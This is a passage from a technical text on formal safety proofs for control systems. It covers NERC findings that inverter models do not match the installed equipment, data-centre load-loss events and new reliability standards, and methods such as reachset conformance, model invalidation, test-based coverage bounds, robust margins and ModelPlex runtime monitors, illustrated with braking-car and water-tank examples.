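| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| Down-droop gain | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Up-droop gain | 41% | 70% | 46% |
| Deadband below 60 Hz | 42% | 68% | 35% |
| Deadband above 60 Hz | 40% | 70% | 33% |
| Voltage at which low-voltage ride-through begins | 38% | 69% | 27% |
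| Voltage at which high-voltage ride-through begins | 52% | 66% | 37% |

The down-droop gain determines how much a solar or wind farm reduces its power when the frequency is too high. Suppose the frequency rises 0.3 Hz (0.5% of 60 Hz) beyond the deadband, the range in which the controller is set not to respond. A 100 MW farm with a gain of 20 reduces its output by 20 × 0.5% = 10%, or 10 MW. With a gain of 33, it reduces its output by about 17 MW. The interconnection-wide model used the owner's reported gain in only 30% of cases. So the models are fairly reliable about whether a farm responds to frequency, but much less reliable about how strongly it responds.

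Agreement was even lower, at 27%, for the voltage at which an inverter switches to low-voltage ride-through. This setting determines which equations apply. If the real inverter switches at 90% of normal voltage and the modelled one at 80%, a dip to 85% puts them in different modes. They may then inject quite different currents, even if every other parameter is correct.

The files usually agreed better with each other than with the equipment. For the low-voltage setting, the value owners entered as part of their model matched their model file in 93% of cases, but matched the setting they reported from the field in only 35%. A planner who compares one file with another could therefore find that they agree and still learn little about the actual wind or solar farm. Owners may have left default values in the files or failed to update them after changing the equipment, but it is impossible to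 tell which from the percentages alone.

These figures measure agreement between records. They do not mean that simulations are right 30% of the time, or that 70% of wind and solar farms would fail in a disturbance. NERC did not measure the field settings itself, so an owner's mistake in the worksheet would count as a mismatch. The report also does not state how close two values had to be to match, and a small difference in a deadband might have almost no effect. On the other hand, owners who could not find their data were probably less likely to take part, and their models may be worse.

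A model can be inaccurate even when all its settings are correct, because it may lack the equations for some behaviour, such as the false frequency measurement at Blue Cut. Engineers need both the survey, which detects wrong parameters, and comparisons of simulations with recorded disturbances, which can also expose missing behaviour.

About 66% of the reported protection settings did not allow the full range that the inverters could withstand, so many inverters would disconnect in disturbances they could physically survive. NERC considers the settings unnecessarily restrictive overall, although some margin is reasonable for the safety of equipment and workers. These settings can also make simulations wrong. If a planner assumes that each inverter rides through everything its hardware can tolerate, the simulation will keep some inverters connected that would trip in reality.

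Owners also limited about 20% of facilities to the reactive power that a power factor of 0.95 allows at each level of output. An inverter with a capacity of 100 MVA that produces 50 MW could in principle supply or absorb √(100² − 50²) = 87 Mvar, but at a power factor of 0.95 it is limited to about 16 Mvar. This calculation ignores other equipment limits, but it shows how much voltage control a single setting can remove. That unused capability looks more valuable after the Iberian blackout.

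### Alerts and standards for model validation

On 20 May 2025, NERC followed the survey with a Level 3 alert, its most urgent kind. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) states that current planning processes had not predicted the major disturbances. More seriously, NERC could not reproduce in its own studies what the grid and the inverters had done. Planners can fail to predict an event because nobody thought to simulate the right fault. After the event, engineers know which fault occurred, so if they still can't reproduce the result, the model or its data is probably wrong or incomplete.

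In the alert, NERC asks transmission planners to require evidence that each model matches measured responses of the product and that its parameters match the equipment on site. It also asks them to review wind and solar farms that are already operating. Owners are asked to check that what they install is what engineers studied, and to test changes in the model before making them in the field. NERC warns that a firmware update can reset control parameters to factory values. Routine maintenance can therefore make the equipment differ from its model, even if the owner approved a valid model and configured the equipment correctly.

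Recipients had to acknowledge the alert and answer its questions by August 2025, but faced no penalties if they did not carry out the recommended actions. NERC had already found that owners were not following its voluntary recommendations, so it had reason to doubt that the alert would be enough.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes the reliability standards that NERC writes binding by approving them, and it can enforce them. In Order 901, issued in 2023, FERC told NERC to write standards for inverter-based resources, covering shared data, model validation, planning studies and performance. In February 2026, FERC approved five standards on data and models in its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards*.

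The order distinguishes validation, in which engineers compare a simulation with measurements, from verification, in which they check a model's structure and parameters against the documents that describe the equipment's design and settings. Verification in this sense is not a mathematical proof. The survey's comparison of settings was closer to verification, though NERC had to rely on what owners reported.

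Three of the approved standards matter most here:

- MOD-032-2 sets out which modelling data the owners of generators and networks must supply to planners.
- MOD-026-2 requires owners to verify and validate the models of their equipment, and generally to supply electromagnetic transient (EMT) models of inverter-based resources.
- MOD-033-3 requires planners to compare their models of the grid with its actual behaviour at least once every 24 months, including its behaviour in a local disturbance.

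The last requirement addresses drift as well as omissions, since a model that passed one comparison has to pass another later. But up to two years could pass before a routine comparison reveals the effect of a software update. A comparison also tests only the behavior that the chosen disturbance triggers, so a voltage dip that never reaches an inverter's ride-through threshold gives no evidence about how the inverter behaves below it. Order 901 also requires disturbance recorders at wind and solar farms, which should help engineers identify the equipment responsible when a comparison fails.

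Six grid operators, including those of Texas and New England, objected to an exemption in MOD-026-2. An owner need not supply an EMT model if the facility began operating before the standard took effect and the manufacturer no longer supports such a model. The operators argued that this leaves planners to find models of equipment they neither own nor know well. They also feared that manufacturers would have less reason to maintain old models. NERC replied that an owner without the manufacturer's help would have to build a model from extensive tests, which could endanger the grid by stressing the facility. Planners could instead use a generic model with parameters from a similar facility.

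FERC kept the exemption and expects its effect to be limited, because owners have to document that the manufacturer's support has ended. The objection to dangerous tests is serious, but a generic model with borrowed parameters is also a weak basis for a proof, since it may leave out the software behaviour that caused the earlier surprises. Some older facilities may have no accurate model available at a reasonable cost.

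The standards are only part of the work. According to Texas RE, which monitors compliance with NERC's standards in Texas, a separate project on EMT models in interconnection studies was on hold in late August 2026. These studies examine a new facility before it joins the grid, when its design is still relatively easy to change. Texas RE also reported that NERC's programme for analysing disturbances used a 500 MW threshold, due for review in 2026. Smaller unexpected losses can reveal the same model errors with much less disruption, if someone investigates them.

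### Data centres that disconnect together

Planners have traditionally worried about losing a large generator, but on 10 July 2024 the grid of the eastern United States unexpectedly lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains how equipment that worked as designed caused this.

A surge arrester failed on a 230 kV line and caused a short circuit. Relays disconnected the line, then reconnected it automatically in case the fault had been temporary, as many faults are. They were set to try this up to three times at each end of the line. The fault was permanent, so the attempts led to six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and lowered the local voltage to 25–40% of normal.

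A data centre's batteries can easily cover an interruption of that length, and many power supplies return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But power supplies that count disturbances typically switch the data centre to backup power after three in one minute, and keep it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The second dip came half a second after the first, and the third about 16 seconds after the first. At the third dip, roughly 1,260 MW disconnected and did not return for hours.

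The grid's planners had not anticipated this, although the reclosing sequence was on record. If they had known about the counters, they could have spaced the reclosing attempts so that no more than two dips occurred in any minute. As with the South Australian turbines, which had counted dips eight years earlier, the models omitted how the equipment responds to repeated faults. NERC found that this event did little harm. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower the voltage, which had reached 107% of normal. A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025.

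The largest event so far came on 22 July 2026, in the Virginia part of the grid that PJM operates. At 7:56 a.m., a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service. Relays cleared the fault correctly, but data centres with a demand of 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The sudden loss of load raised the voltage, which led another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. PJM's total load dropped from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, a net loss of about 3,800 MW. PJM later put the loss at 3.9 GW.

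The second wave of losses is more worrying because a model that includes only how data centres respond to the original voltage dip predicts the first loss but not the high voltage that causes the second. In Iberia, each loss of generation raised the voltage and led to further losses. In Virginia, the loss of demand had the same effect, but the sequence stopped there, and PJM brought generation and demand back within the required balance in nine minutes, within the 30-minute limit. Events of this size are near misses for the grid, but they clearly contradict the assumption that data centres stay connected after an ordinary fault.

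PJM staff compared the problem with the early years of wind and solar power, when inverters also disconnected during minor disturbances. PJM and its members responded in 2019 with voluntary ride-through guidelines for those generators. Regulators have moved faster towards binding rules for data centres.

Regulators first had to decide whom the rules should cover. As of August 2026, data centres were not registered with NERC or subject to its reliability standards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) reported that NERC's board voted in April to issue a Level 3 alert about them. NERC (2026) addressed the alert to planners, network owners and grid operators. In July, six days before the Virginia event, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file standards for computational loads by the end of the year and to develop rules for registering their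 owners.

The draft standards that NERC (2026) published for comment in August cover three areas: connection studies and modelling data; operational data and communications; and protection coordination and disturbance recording. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported in October that the standards had passed their final ballot and would apply to loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November.

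NERC's first set of standards would give planners better information about data centres, but it does not set the voltages and frequencies that data centres must ride through. PJM expects NERC to add those requirements in 2027 and wants its own in the meantime. PJM (2026) announced a first version in September, after FERC raised the concern that PJM's tariff contained no ride-through requirements for large loads.

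The proposal PJM filed on 16 November would take effect on 16 January 2027 and also covers computational loads of 50 MW or more. New data centres would have to show that they comply before they connect. Existing ones would have to do so within a year of the effective date or of the start of commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM already serves about 10 GW of such load and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030.

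PJM argues that the proposed limits would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them. That is plausible, since the original fault was routine and relays cleared it properly. Compliance is harder to guarantee, because it depends on the settings of power supplies and protection systems inside privately owned buildings. PJM's voluntary guidelines for wind and solar power were five years old when NERC's survey of North American owners found that two thirds of reported inverter protection settings were narrower than the equipment allowed. A proof can safely rely on a written ride-through limit only if someone checks those settings on site, and again after they change.

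## How can the limits of a model be measured and built into the proof?

A proof about a grid depends on many conditions, such as a ride-through limit. Engineers can write down all these conditions as a validity envelope, the range of states, inputs, parameters and surroundings within which they trust a plant model. They can then test how closely the model matches the plant inside that range, and prove the controller safe for every plant consistent with the test results.

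### What a validity envelope has to state

For the braking car, a validity envelope might include speeds up to 20 m/s, brake commands from zero to full, decelerations of 4–6 m/s² under full braking, downhill slopes of up to 5%, and dry or wet roads but not ice. For some plants, the envelope also needs to cover recent history. The South Australian wind turbines, for example, cut their output after several voltage dips.

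The envelope has to state how fast the commands may change, a limit that is easy to forget. For example, the model dx/dt = u from the earlier example of unmodelled lags leaves out two lags of 0.1 s each. Its response is wrong by about 20% for commands that vary at 1 radian per second, but by 112% at 10 radians per second.

Listing the tested range of each condition separately can also suggest more coverage than the tests provide. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured a car's front brake on a test bench. They distinguished four temperature and three surface conditions while the brake was run in, then four starting temperatures and two surface conditions for the test itself, which makes 96 combinations. Their eight tests included each condition at least once but left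 88 combinations untried. For example, no test combined a wet disc with a starting temperature above 25 °C.

Engineers already use several kinds of envelope. In simulation, a validity frame records the conditions of a model's supporting experiments, the quantities compared and the error accepted, so that others can repeat the comparison. Makers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, which lists the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which they designed the system. It usually gives no figure for how accurate any model is under those conditions.

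A proof covers the whole design domain only if that domain lies inside the plant model's validity frame. If the domain includes rain but every brake test took place on a dry road, the proof has a gap that engineers can find only by comparing the domain with the frame. Such a comparison might have helped the X-43A project, whose planned trajectory would probably have fallen outside a validity frame based on typical Pegasus flights.

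### When does a proved property carry over to the plant?

An envelope states where the model should hold, but not how closely the plant has to match it there. Conformance fills this gap. It is a defined relation between model and plant that lets a property proved of the model carry over to the plant. The form that suits safety proofs best is reachset conformance, which Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, define through test cases. A test case m consists of a starting state and a sequence of inputs. The model is reachset-conformant if, for every test case m and every time step k,

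Y(plant, m, k) ⊆ Y(model, m, k),

where Y is the set of outputs that the system can reach at step k under all the uncertainty it is subject to.

Suppose that in the model, full braking slows the car at anywhere from 4 to 6 m/s², and the car starts braking at 20 m/s. Two seconds later, the modelled car is moving at 8–12 m/s and has covered 28–32 m. The model is conformant only if the real car's speed and distance always fall within these ranges, and within the corresponding ranges at every other moment and from every other starting state.

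If a model is conformant, its set contains every output the plant can produce, so the plant is safe if that set contains no unsafe output. Lützow and Althoff note that conformance is also necessary for transferring safety properties in general. If the plant could produce an output outside the model's set, someone could define that output as the unsafe one. The model would then be proved safe even though the plant could produce an unsafe output.

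Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, compare reachset conformance with two stricter relations. One of these, trace conformance, requires a single run of the model to reproduce a whole measured sequence. For example, a model might assume that a car braking from 20 m/s has an unknown but constant deceleration during each stop, and predict a speed of 14–16 m/s after one second and 8–12 m/s after two. A real car whose brakes fade might slow to 14 m/s and then to 10 m/s. Reachset conformance allows this because each speed lies in the model's set for that time. Trace conformance would rule it out because a modelled car at 14 m/s after one second must be at 8 m/s after two. Reachset conformance can therefore hold even when a statement such as "the brakes never weaken during a stop" is true of the model and false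 of the car.

Simulation conformance also requires the model to match the plant's internal states, such as brake temperature. It transfers the widest range of properties, but engineers can check it only if they can measure those states. In simulated tests with a pendulum and a small quadrotor, models fitted for reachset conformance enclosed nearly all unseen measurements but could not reproduce any unseen trace. For the quadrotor, simulation conformance required reachable sets about 67% larger in each dimension. Engineers who only need to prove that a car never hits an obstacle can therefore choose the weakest relation and keep the model tighter.

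### Enlarging the uncertainty until the data fit

To build a conformant model, engineers usually start with ordinary equations that predict the most likely behaviour. They add uncertain terms where the plant might deviate, for instance in the friction, input or sensor reading. An optimisation program then searches for the smallest ranges for these terms that make the model's reachable sets contain every measurement.

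For the car, suppose the deceleration estimated from earlier data is 5.3 m/s², and three new tests give 4.8, 5.4 and 5.7 m/s². The smallest symmetric range around that estimate that includes all three results is 5.3 ± 0.5 m/s². With several uncertain terms, there are many ways to enclose the same data, so the program minimises the total size of the reachable sets. For the methods described here, this minimisation is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve reliably.

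In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) applied the method to a robot arm that presses its tip against a wooden board. Their model has one mode for free movement and another for contact, with uncertainty in both modes and in the transition between them. They fitted it to ten tests, five at an approach speed of 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s. Each test lasted two seconds and produced 2,000 measurements.

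The team then ran the robot five times at each of three speeds in between, 0.125, 0.15 and 0.175 m/s, and the model enclosed every measurement. It did not enclose every measurement at 0.25 m/s, because the impact tilted the robot's mounting, which the model treats as rigid. The robot was built for speeds up to 0.2 m/s. When the team added one test at 0.25 m/s to the data and refitted the model, it enclosed the fast runs too. But its allowance for error in the measured force grew from 154 N to 240 N in either direction, which makes it harder to prove that the force stays below a limit such as 300 N.

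The new model still has no equation for a tilting mount. The fitting accounts for the tilt by assuming a larger measurement error. This is enough to enclose the force at that speed, but it gives little reason to trust the model at 0.3 m/s, where the mount may tilt further.

A model can enclose all its data and still be unsuitable for designing a controller. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, fitted six models to 33 minutes of recordings from a six-joint robot arm. Four of the models left out the communication delay between the computer and the motors, which the other two represented as 4 milliseconds in each direction. All six enclosed the recordings because the method enlarges each model's uncertainty until it does.

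The team then used an optimiser to choose the controller's gains for each model. For the models without the delay, it often chose gains so high that the real arm became unstable. For the first joint, the simplest model led to a position gain of 10,000, compared with about 370 for the most detailed one. Liu and colleagues explain that reachset conformance does not transfer stability from a model to a plant, and that the recordings came from a gentler controller that hardly excited the missing dynamics. Their remedy was to run the new controller, add the resulting data and repeat the fit until the model enclosed everything the robot did.

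Conformance is more helpful when engineers assemble a system from parts. In the brake study, Lützow and colleagues prove that connecting conformant models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop produces a conformant model of the whole system. A manufacturer with five subsystems in three versions each could therefore study 15 subsystem models instead of 243 complete systems. The combined model is usually more conservative than one fitted to the whole system. The theorem also assumes that each part's model is conformant for every input the part may receive, but fitting a model establishes this only for the inputs tested. A controller that sends much faster commands than those tested can violate the assumption, as happened with the robot arm.

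### Data that no admitted model could produce

Engineers fit a model by widening its allowed ranges until they cover the data. In model invalidation, they fix the ranges first and look for a measurement that no model within those ranges could have produced. One such measurement is enough to reject the whole set of models.

Suppose the car's model allows decelerations from 4 to 6 m/s², and the speedometer is accurate to 0.5 m/s. In a test, the car brakes fully and its measured speed falls from 20 to 13.5 m/s in two seconds. Let v be the true speed and t the time since braking began. In the model, v + 4t can never increase, because v falls by at least 4 m/s every second. But in the test, v + 4t was at most 20.5 at the start and at least 13 + 8 = 21 two seconds later. No deceleration in the allowed range fits these readings, so the model is wrong for this car or this road. This argument uses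 a barrier certificate in reverse, with a function that separates the data from every behavior the model allows.

Measurements from real machines often contradict the model. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work on robot arms in which researchers assumed a fixed limit on the measurement error and searched for parameter values consistent with all the data. They frequently found none. They then raised the limit by hand and excluded some measurements as outliers.

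The fitting methods can fail in a similar way. If a measurement deviates in a direction that none of the uncertain terms affects, widening those terms cannot enclose it. This happens in the pendulum example of Lützow and colleagues when the model calculates each new angle exactly from the previous angle and velocity. Any pair of measured states that breaks this rule makes the fitting problem unsolvable, from which the engineer can infer that an uncertain term is missing or that the equations are too restrictive.

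Removing outliers is reasonable if the sensor glitches that caused them have no effect on the plant. But during the Blue Cut Fire, false frequency readings made the inverters trip. An engineer who had deleted such readings from the test data would have deleted the evidence that inverters could trip this way. It is safer to exclude a measurement only after finding its cause and showing that the controller never acts on it.

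Invalidation is also less informative when the model allows a wider range of behavior. A model that allows any deceleration between 0 and 10 m/s² would be consistent with almost every brake test, but nearly useless for proving that the car can stop.

### How much can a series of successful tests prove?

Nobody can run every possible test, so measurements can refute conformance but never fully establish it. They can still limit how often it fails. Suppose a team fixes its model and then runs n new, independent tests, and the model encloses the plant's behaviour in all of them. The calculation used for the driverless car's 300 miles then gives a 95% upper bound on p, the probability that a test falls outside the model:

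p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 successful tests, the failure rate could still be 1%. For Tang and Althoff's 15 unseen runs between 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, the exact bound is 18%, even if those runs were a fair sample of normal use. To support a failure rate of one in a million, a team would need about three million tests without a failure.

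Tests that engineers used to fit the model count for less, because the fitting made the model enclose them. If the team fits a single range to n tests, that range is just wide enough for the most extreme of them. A new test falls outside only if it is more extreme than all the others. If all the tests come from the same conditions, the chance of this is at most 1 in n + 1. With d fitted ranges, up to d extreme tests can determine the result. The average probability that the model encloses a new test is then at least

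1 − d/(n + 1).

In the brake study, the team fitted six ranges to six of the eight tests. The resulting model also enclosed the other two, but the formula guarantees average coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. Lützow and colleagues state that eight tests are enough to demonstrate the method but that a practically useful guarantee would need considerably more.

A bound on the average still allows an unlucky set of tests to produce a poor model, so Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff also give a bound with a stated confidence. For their pendulum, which has five fitted ranges, 500 tests guarantee 95% coverage with more than 99.9999% confidence, and 98% coverage at the same confidence takes about 1,160 tests. At the more common 95% confidence, 99% coverage takes 299 tests for one fitted range and 913 for five. With one range, their formula reduces to (1 − p)^n, the expression behind the 3/n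 bound.

The bounds' coverage fell below the level guaranteed with 99% confidence in only five of 2,400 fits to simulated data, where up to 24 would have been acceptable. When fitted to recordings of a large industrial robot, 200 short segments at a time, the model enclosed about 98% of unseen segments, slightly more than the guaranteed average of 97%.

All these calculations require independent tests from the conditions in which the model will later be used. Liu and colleagues treated every sampling instant in their 33 minutes of data as the start of a new test, which gave 497,880 tests per joint. These tests are not independent, because they overlap almost completely and come from one arm with one initial controller. If they were, the 3/n formula would put the failure rate below 0.001%. The tests were useful for fitting, but they did not predict how the arm would behave with higher gains.

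Even independent tests give only a weak bound on failures in conditions they rarely include. If only 3 of 300 successful brake tests took place on ice, the car might still fail in up to 63% of icy stops. The overall bound of 1% applies to drivers who brake on ice as rarely as the test team did, but not to those who do so more often, such as drivers who move to the mountains.

All eight tests in the brake study used the same pressure command, disc and pads, so they provide no statistical guarantee for gentle braking or new pads. When the team doubled one gain in the software that controls brake pressure, the pressure rose faster and left the old reachable set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the test. Lützow and colleagues likewise warn that their guarantees do not hold under changed operating conditions.

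### Proving safety for a whole set of plants

Once engineers know the range of plants that the tests leave possible, they can prove the controller safe for all of them at once. For the car, the barrier certificate was B = v²/(2b) − gap, where b is the deceleration assumed in the rule. If the real brakes deliver a, and a disturbance such as a downhill slope takes away up to w, then B changes during braking at a rate of at most

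v(1 − (a − w)/b).

This is never positive if b is at most a − w. The engineer must therefore choose b for the weakest brakes and the strongest disturbance in the envelope. A barrier certificate that meets its conditions for every allowed parameter and disturbance is called a robust barrier function.

Each allowance increases the gap the rule requires. In the following table, the slope reduces the deceleration by 0.49 m/s². The 0.14 s delay is the dead time of the hydraulic unit on the test bench, during which the car is assumed to hold its speed.

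| What the proof allows for | Required gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Braking at exactly 6 m/s² | 33.3 m |
| Braking at anything from 4 to 6 m/s² | 50.0 m |
| Also a downhill slope of up to 5% | 57.0 m |
| Also 0.14 s before the brakes respond | 59.8 m |
| Also a sensor that overstates the gap by up to 2 m | 61.8 m |

The final gap is almost twice the original one, although no single allowance is extreme. Allowances also lower the permitted speed. With 33.3 m of clear road ahead, the original rule allows 72 km/h, but the rule for brakes that deliver 4 to 6 m/s² allows only 59 km/h.

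Ranges of parameters and disturbances do not describe missing fast dynamics well. For linear systems, engineers instead set a bound on the model's error at each frequency. They allow any plant whose response differs from the model's by at most a fraction W, which depends on the frequency, provided the difference introduces no new instability. Let T be the ratio of the output's amplitude to the target signal's at each frequency in the modelled loop. The loop is stable for every allowed plant if W × T is below 1 at all frequencies.

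For the plant dx/dt = u with the controller u = −Kx, T is K/√(ω² + K²), where ω is the frequency in radians per second. At 10 radians per second, the two missing lags make W equal to 1.12. With K = 10, T is 0.71 and the product of W and T is 0.79, which passes the test. With K = 25, T is 0.93 and the product is 1.04, which fails. Checking all frequencies gives a limit of K = 20, the same as the Routh criterion gave for the exact equations. In this example, the error bound allows as high a gain as knowing the lags exactly, and it also covers many other plants.

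Engineers rarely know W this precisely. If they double it at every frequency to be safe, the largest gain that passes the test drops from 20 to about 3.8. A pure delay also needs a larger W than the lags do, because its relative error reaches 200% at some frequencies. But unlike the fitted sets for the robot arm, a correct frequency bound guarantees that a controller that passes the test also stabilizes the real plant.

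### How wide should the margins be?

The best argument for wide margins is that engineers tend to underestimate how wrong their models are. In the X-43A's case, the known errors were large enough to use up the whole required gain margin. A margin also protects against untested combinations of conditions, such as a hot, wet brake disc. There is little reason to set a margin precisely when a wide one barely affects performance, as with a warehouse robot that stops 10 cm earlier than necessary.

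Wide margins are harder to justify when the causes of the worst values are independent, because those values then seldom occur together. Keeping 61.8 m of space in front of a car at all times allows for weak brakes, a steep road and a faulty sensor all at once. But the causes often aren't independent, as the British outage of 2019 showed. For the car, heavy rain could weaken the grip of the tyres and disturb the sensor at the same time.

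Covering the last few measurements that a model misses can require much wider uncertainty ranges. Lützow and Althoff fitted a model of an automated research vehicle to 84 short recordings and checked it on 304 others. It enclosed 98.9% of the new measurements. Multiplying all the uncertainty ranges by 1.2 raised this to 99.2%, but enclosing every measurement took a factor of 3. In one direction, the allowance for error in the measured position would then grow from 2.8 m to about 8.5 m. Lützow and Althoff attribute the large factor to outliers. A few bad readings can determine how cautiously the vehicle has to drive all the time. Lützow and colleagues also point out in the brake study that a factor chosen by judgement has no statistical guarantee.

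If the margins are too wide, there may be no controller that can be proved safe. Without disturbances, a controller can hold the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u, whose actuator is limited to |u| ≤ 1, anywhere between −1 and 1. If the proof has to allow for a disturbance of up to 0.4, that range shrinks to between −0.6 and 0.6. If the disturbance can exceed 1, no controller can guarantee that x stays within any limits. An engineer who assumes an unrealistically large disturbance may therefore wrongly conclude that the plant cannot be controlled safely.

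A margin that protects one thing can endanger another. The narrow protection settings in NERC's survey protect the inverters, but they also make wind and solar farms disconnect when the grid needs them most. Similarly, a car that brakes very early may surprise the driver behind it. If the proof covers only the obstacle ahead, nothing in it limits how early the car brakes.

A wider margin helps only with the kind of error it covers. No range of decelerations would have covered the racing car's LiDAR faults, and widening the range from 4–6 to 3–7 m/s² would have made the car slower without correcting its steering. Wide margins are therefore most useful for quantities that engineers have measured and know to vary, such as brake force. For behaviour that the model leaves out, tests that might invalidate the model are usually more useful than a wider margin.

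Engineers can avoid much of the loss of performance by dividing the range of conditions that the proof covers. They could prove one rule for dry roads and another, with a larger gap, for wet roads. The car would not need the larger gap on dry roads, but it would have to detect reliably whether the road is wet or dry.

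## How can a running system notice that its assumptions have failed?

A car that keeps a small gap on dry roads and a larger one on wet roads needs a way to detect when the road turns wet. An assumption monitor is a program that compares measurements with an assumption of the proof while the system runs, and raises an alarm if they disagree. The alarm can then switch the system to a fallback controller, for instance one that only brakes. A monitor should raise few false alarms, but it must raise true ones early enough for the fallback to prevent harm. These aims conflict because telling a real change from noise takes time.

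### Checks derived from the proof

A monitor has to check whether the change from one measurement to the next fits the model. Monitoring the safety property itself would raise an alarm only after the car had hit the obstacle. Mitsch and Platzer explain that monitoring the proof's invariant also comes too late. Once the gap is smaller than v²/(2b), the proof no longer guarantees that the car can stop. The invariant also doesn't describe how the car should move, so a car with weak brakes can satisfy it for hours by keeping a large gap.

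ModelPlex, a method introduced in 2014 and extended in 2016, derives runtime checks from the verified model. It starts from a logical formula that is true if some run of the model leads from one measured state to the next. The formula contains differential equations and choices the model leaves open, so an on-board computer could hardly evaluate it in time. A theorem prover therefore simplifies it before deployment by reducing the model's loop to a single iteration, solving the differential equations and deleting every condition that is always true. The result is the monitor, which needs only arithmetic on the measured values. Each simplification is a proof step, so whenever the monitor's conditions hold, the original formula holds too.

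For the water tank from the first section, let x be the earlier level, x⁺ the later one, f⁺ the inflow that the controller chose and t⁺ the time between the measurements. The monitor consists of these conditions:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε

x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺

x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

The first line checks that the controller chose a permitted flow, where −1 stands for draining one litre per second. The second checks that the level changed as the model predicts. The third checks that the level was never negative and that the controller acted again in time. Mitsch and Platzer warn that an engineer writing these conditions by hand could easily make mistakes, such as checking the level only at the end of the period. They prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive measurements passes the checks, the system is safe at the latest measurement.

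ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. The model monitor checks a complete round of control and physics, as in the water tank example. The controller monitor checks only the controller's choice, before the command reaches the actuators. If the model does not permit the command, a verified default action replaces it, so engineers can use an unverified controller, such as a neural network. The prediction monitor calculates whether a limited deviation from the model could make the system unsafe before the controller acts again.

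A model monitor can detect a failed assumption immediately and still be too late to prevent a crash, as the braking car shows. Suppose the car starts to brake at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m, more than the 33.3 m that the proof requires. After 0.1 s, the model predicts a speed of 19.4 m/s, but the measured speed is 19.6 m/s, so the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The monitor raises an alarm at once. But the car has 38 m left and needs 48 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s (32 km/h). The fallback could not have helped, because it could only brake fully, which the car was already doing.

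A prediction monitor helps only a little here. Suppose it allows for brakes as weak as 4 m/s² and checks before each 0.1 s period that the gap will still be at least v²/(2 × 6) when the period ends. At 20 m/s, this requires a gap of 34.0 m instead of 33.3 m. The extra 0.7 m covers brakes that are weak for a tenth of a second. If they stay weak, the car needs 50 m, and it would have kept that distance only if its controller had been proved safe for weaker brakes. Mitsch and Platzer stress that nobody can guarantee safety if the real system may deviate from the model without limit.

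The three monitors therefore protect the system to different degrees. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove that a fallback can always correct a forbidden command, because the fallback replaces the command before it has any physical effect. For a deviation in the physics, they prove only that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had taken over when the deviation began. The monitor detects the deviation one measurement later, and no controller can undo what the plant has done in the meantime.

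### Uncertain sensors

Readings from real sensors almost never satisfy an exact equation such as x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, so a monitor that required an exact match would raise alarms constantly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore assume that every reading is within a known distance Δ of the true value. The monitor accepts two successive readings if some pair of possible true values, each within Δ of its reading, fits the model. For imprecise actuators, it similarly checks whether some force close to the commanded one would explain the motion.

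A passed check then means only that at least one value compatible with the reading fits the model. The actual value may be a different one, so the proof must show that the controller's choice is safe for every value compatible with the reading.

The tolerance can also hide a real fault. Suppose the car's speedometer is accurate to 0.5 m/s, so the measured change in speed between two readings can be wrong by up to 1 m/s. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 6, they cause a discrepancy of only 0.2 m/s in 0.1 s. A monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one may never detect the fault, however long the car brakes. If it also compares readings further apart, it can detect the fault after a little more than half a second, when the discrepancy exceeds 1 m/s and the car has travelled 9.5 m.

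Mitsch and Platzer show the same weakness with an aircraft that measures another aircraft's speed, which their model assumes is constant. The true speed is 0.5 at first, and the sensor is accurate to within Δ = 0.1. A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings accepts any two at most 0.2 apart. In their example, the speed drifts unnoticed for two steps, and the monitor raises an alarm only when two neighbouring readings differ by more than 0.2. Over n steps, such a monitor can accept a deviation of up to 2Δ(n + 1) from the model's prediction, so the undetected deviation can grow without limit.

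The solution is for the monitor to keep a running range of possible true speeds. Suppose the readings are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70. Neighbouring readings are never more than 0.15 apart, so a simple monitor that only compares neighbours passes them all. But the first reading puts the true speed between 0.35 and 0.55, and the second puts it between 0.50 and 0.70, so a constant speed must lie between 0.50 and 0.55. The third reading puts it at 0.60 or higher. No constant speed fits all three readings, so the monitor raises an alarm. It only has to store the two ends of the range, not the old readings.

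Sensor uncertainty makes the derived checks longer, because the prover has to eliminate the unknown true values from them. With it, the check for the water tank contains about 100 arithmetic and logical operators, and the check for a robot that avoids collisions contains about 11,000. Longer checks are harder for people to inspect, but evaluation time grows only in proportion to their length.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

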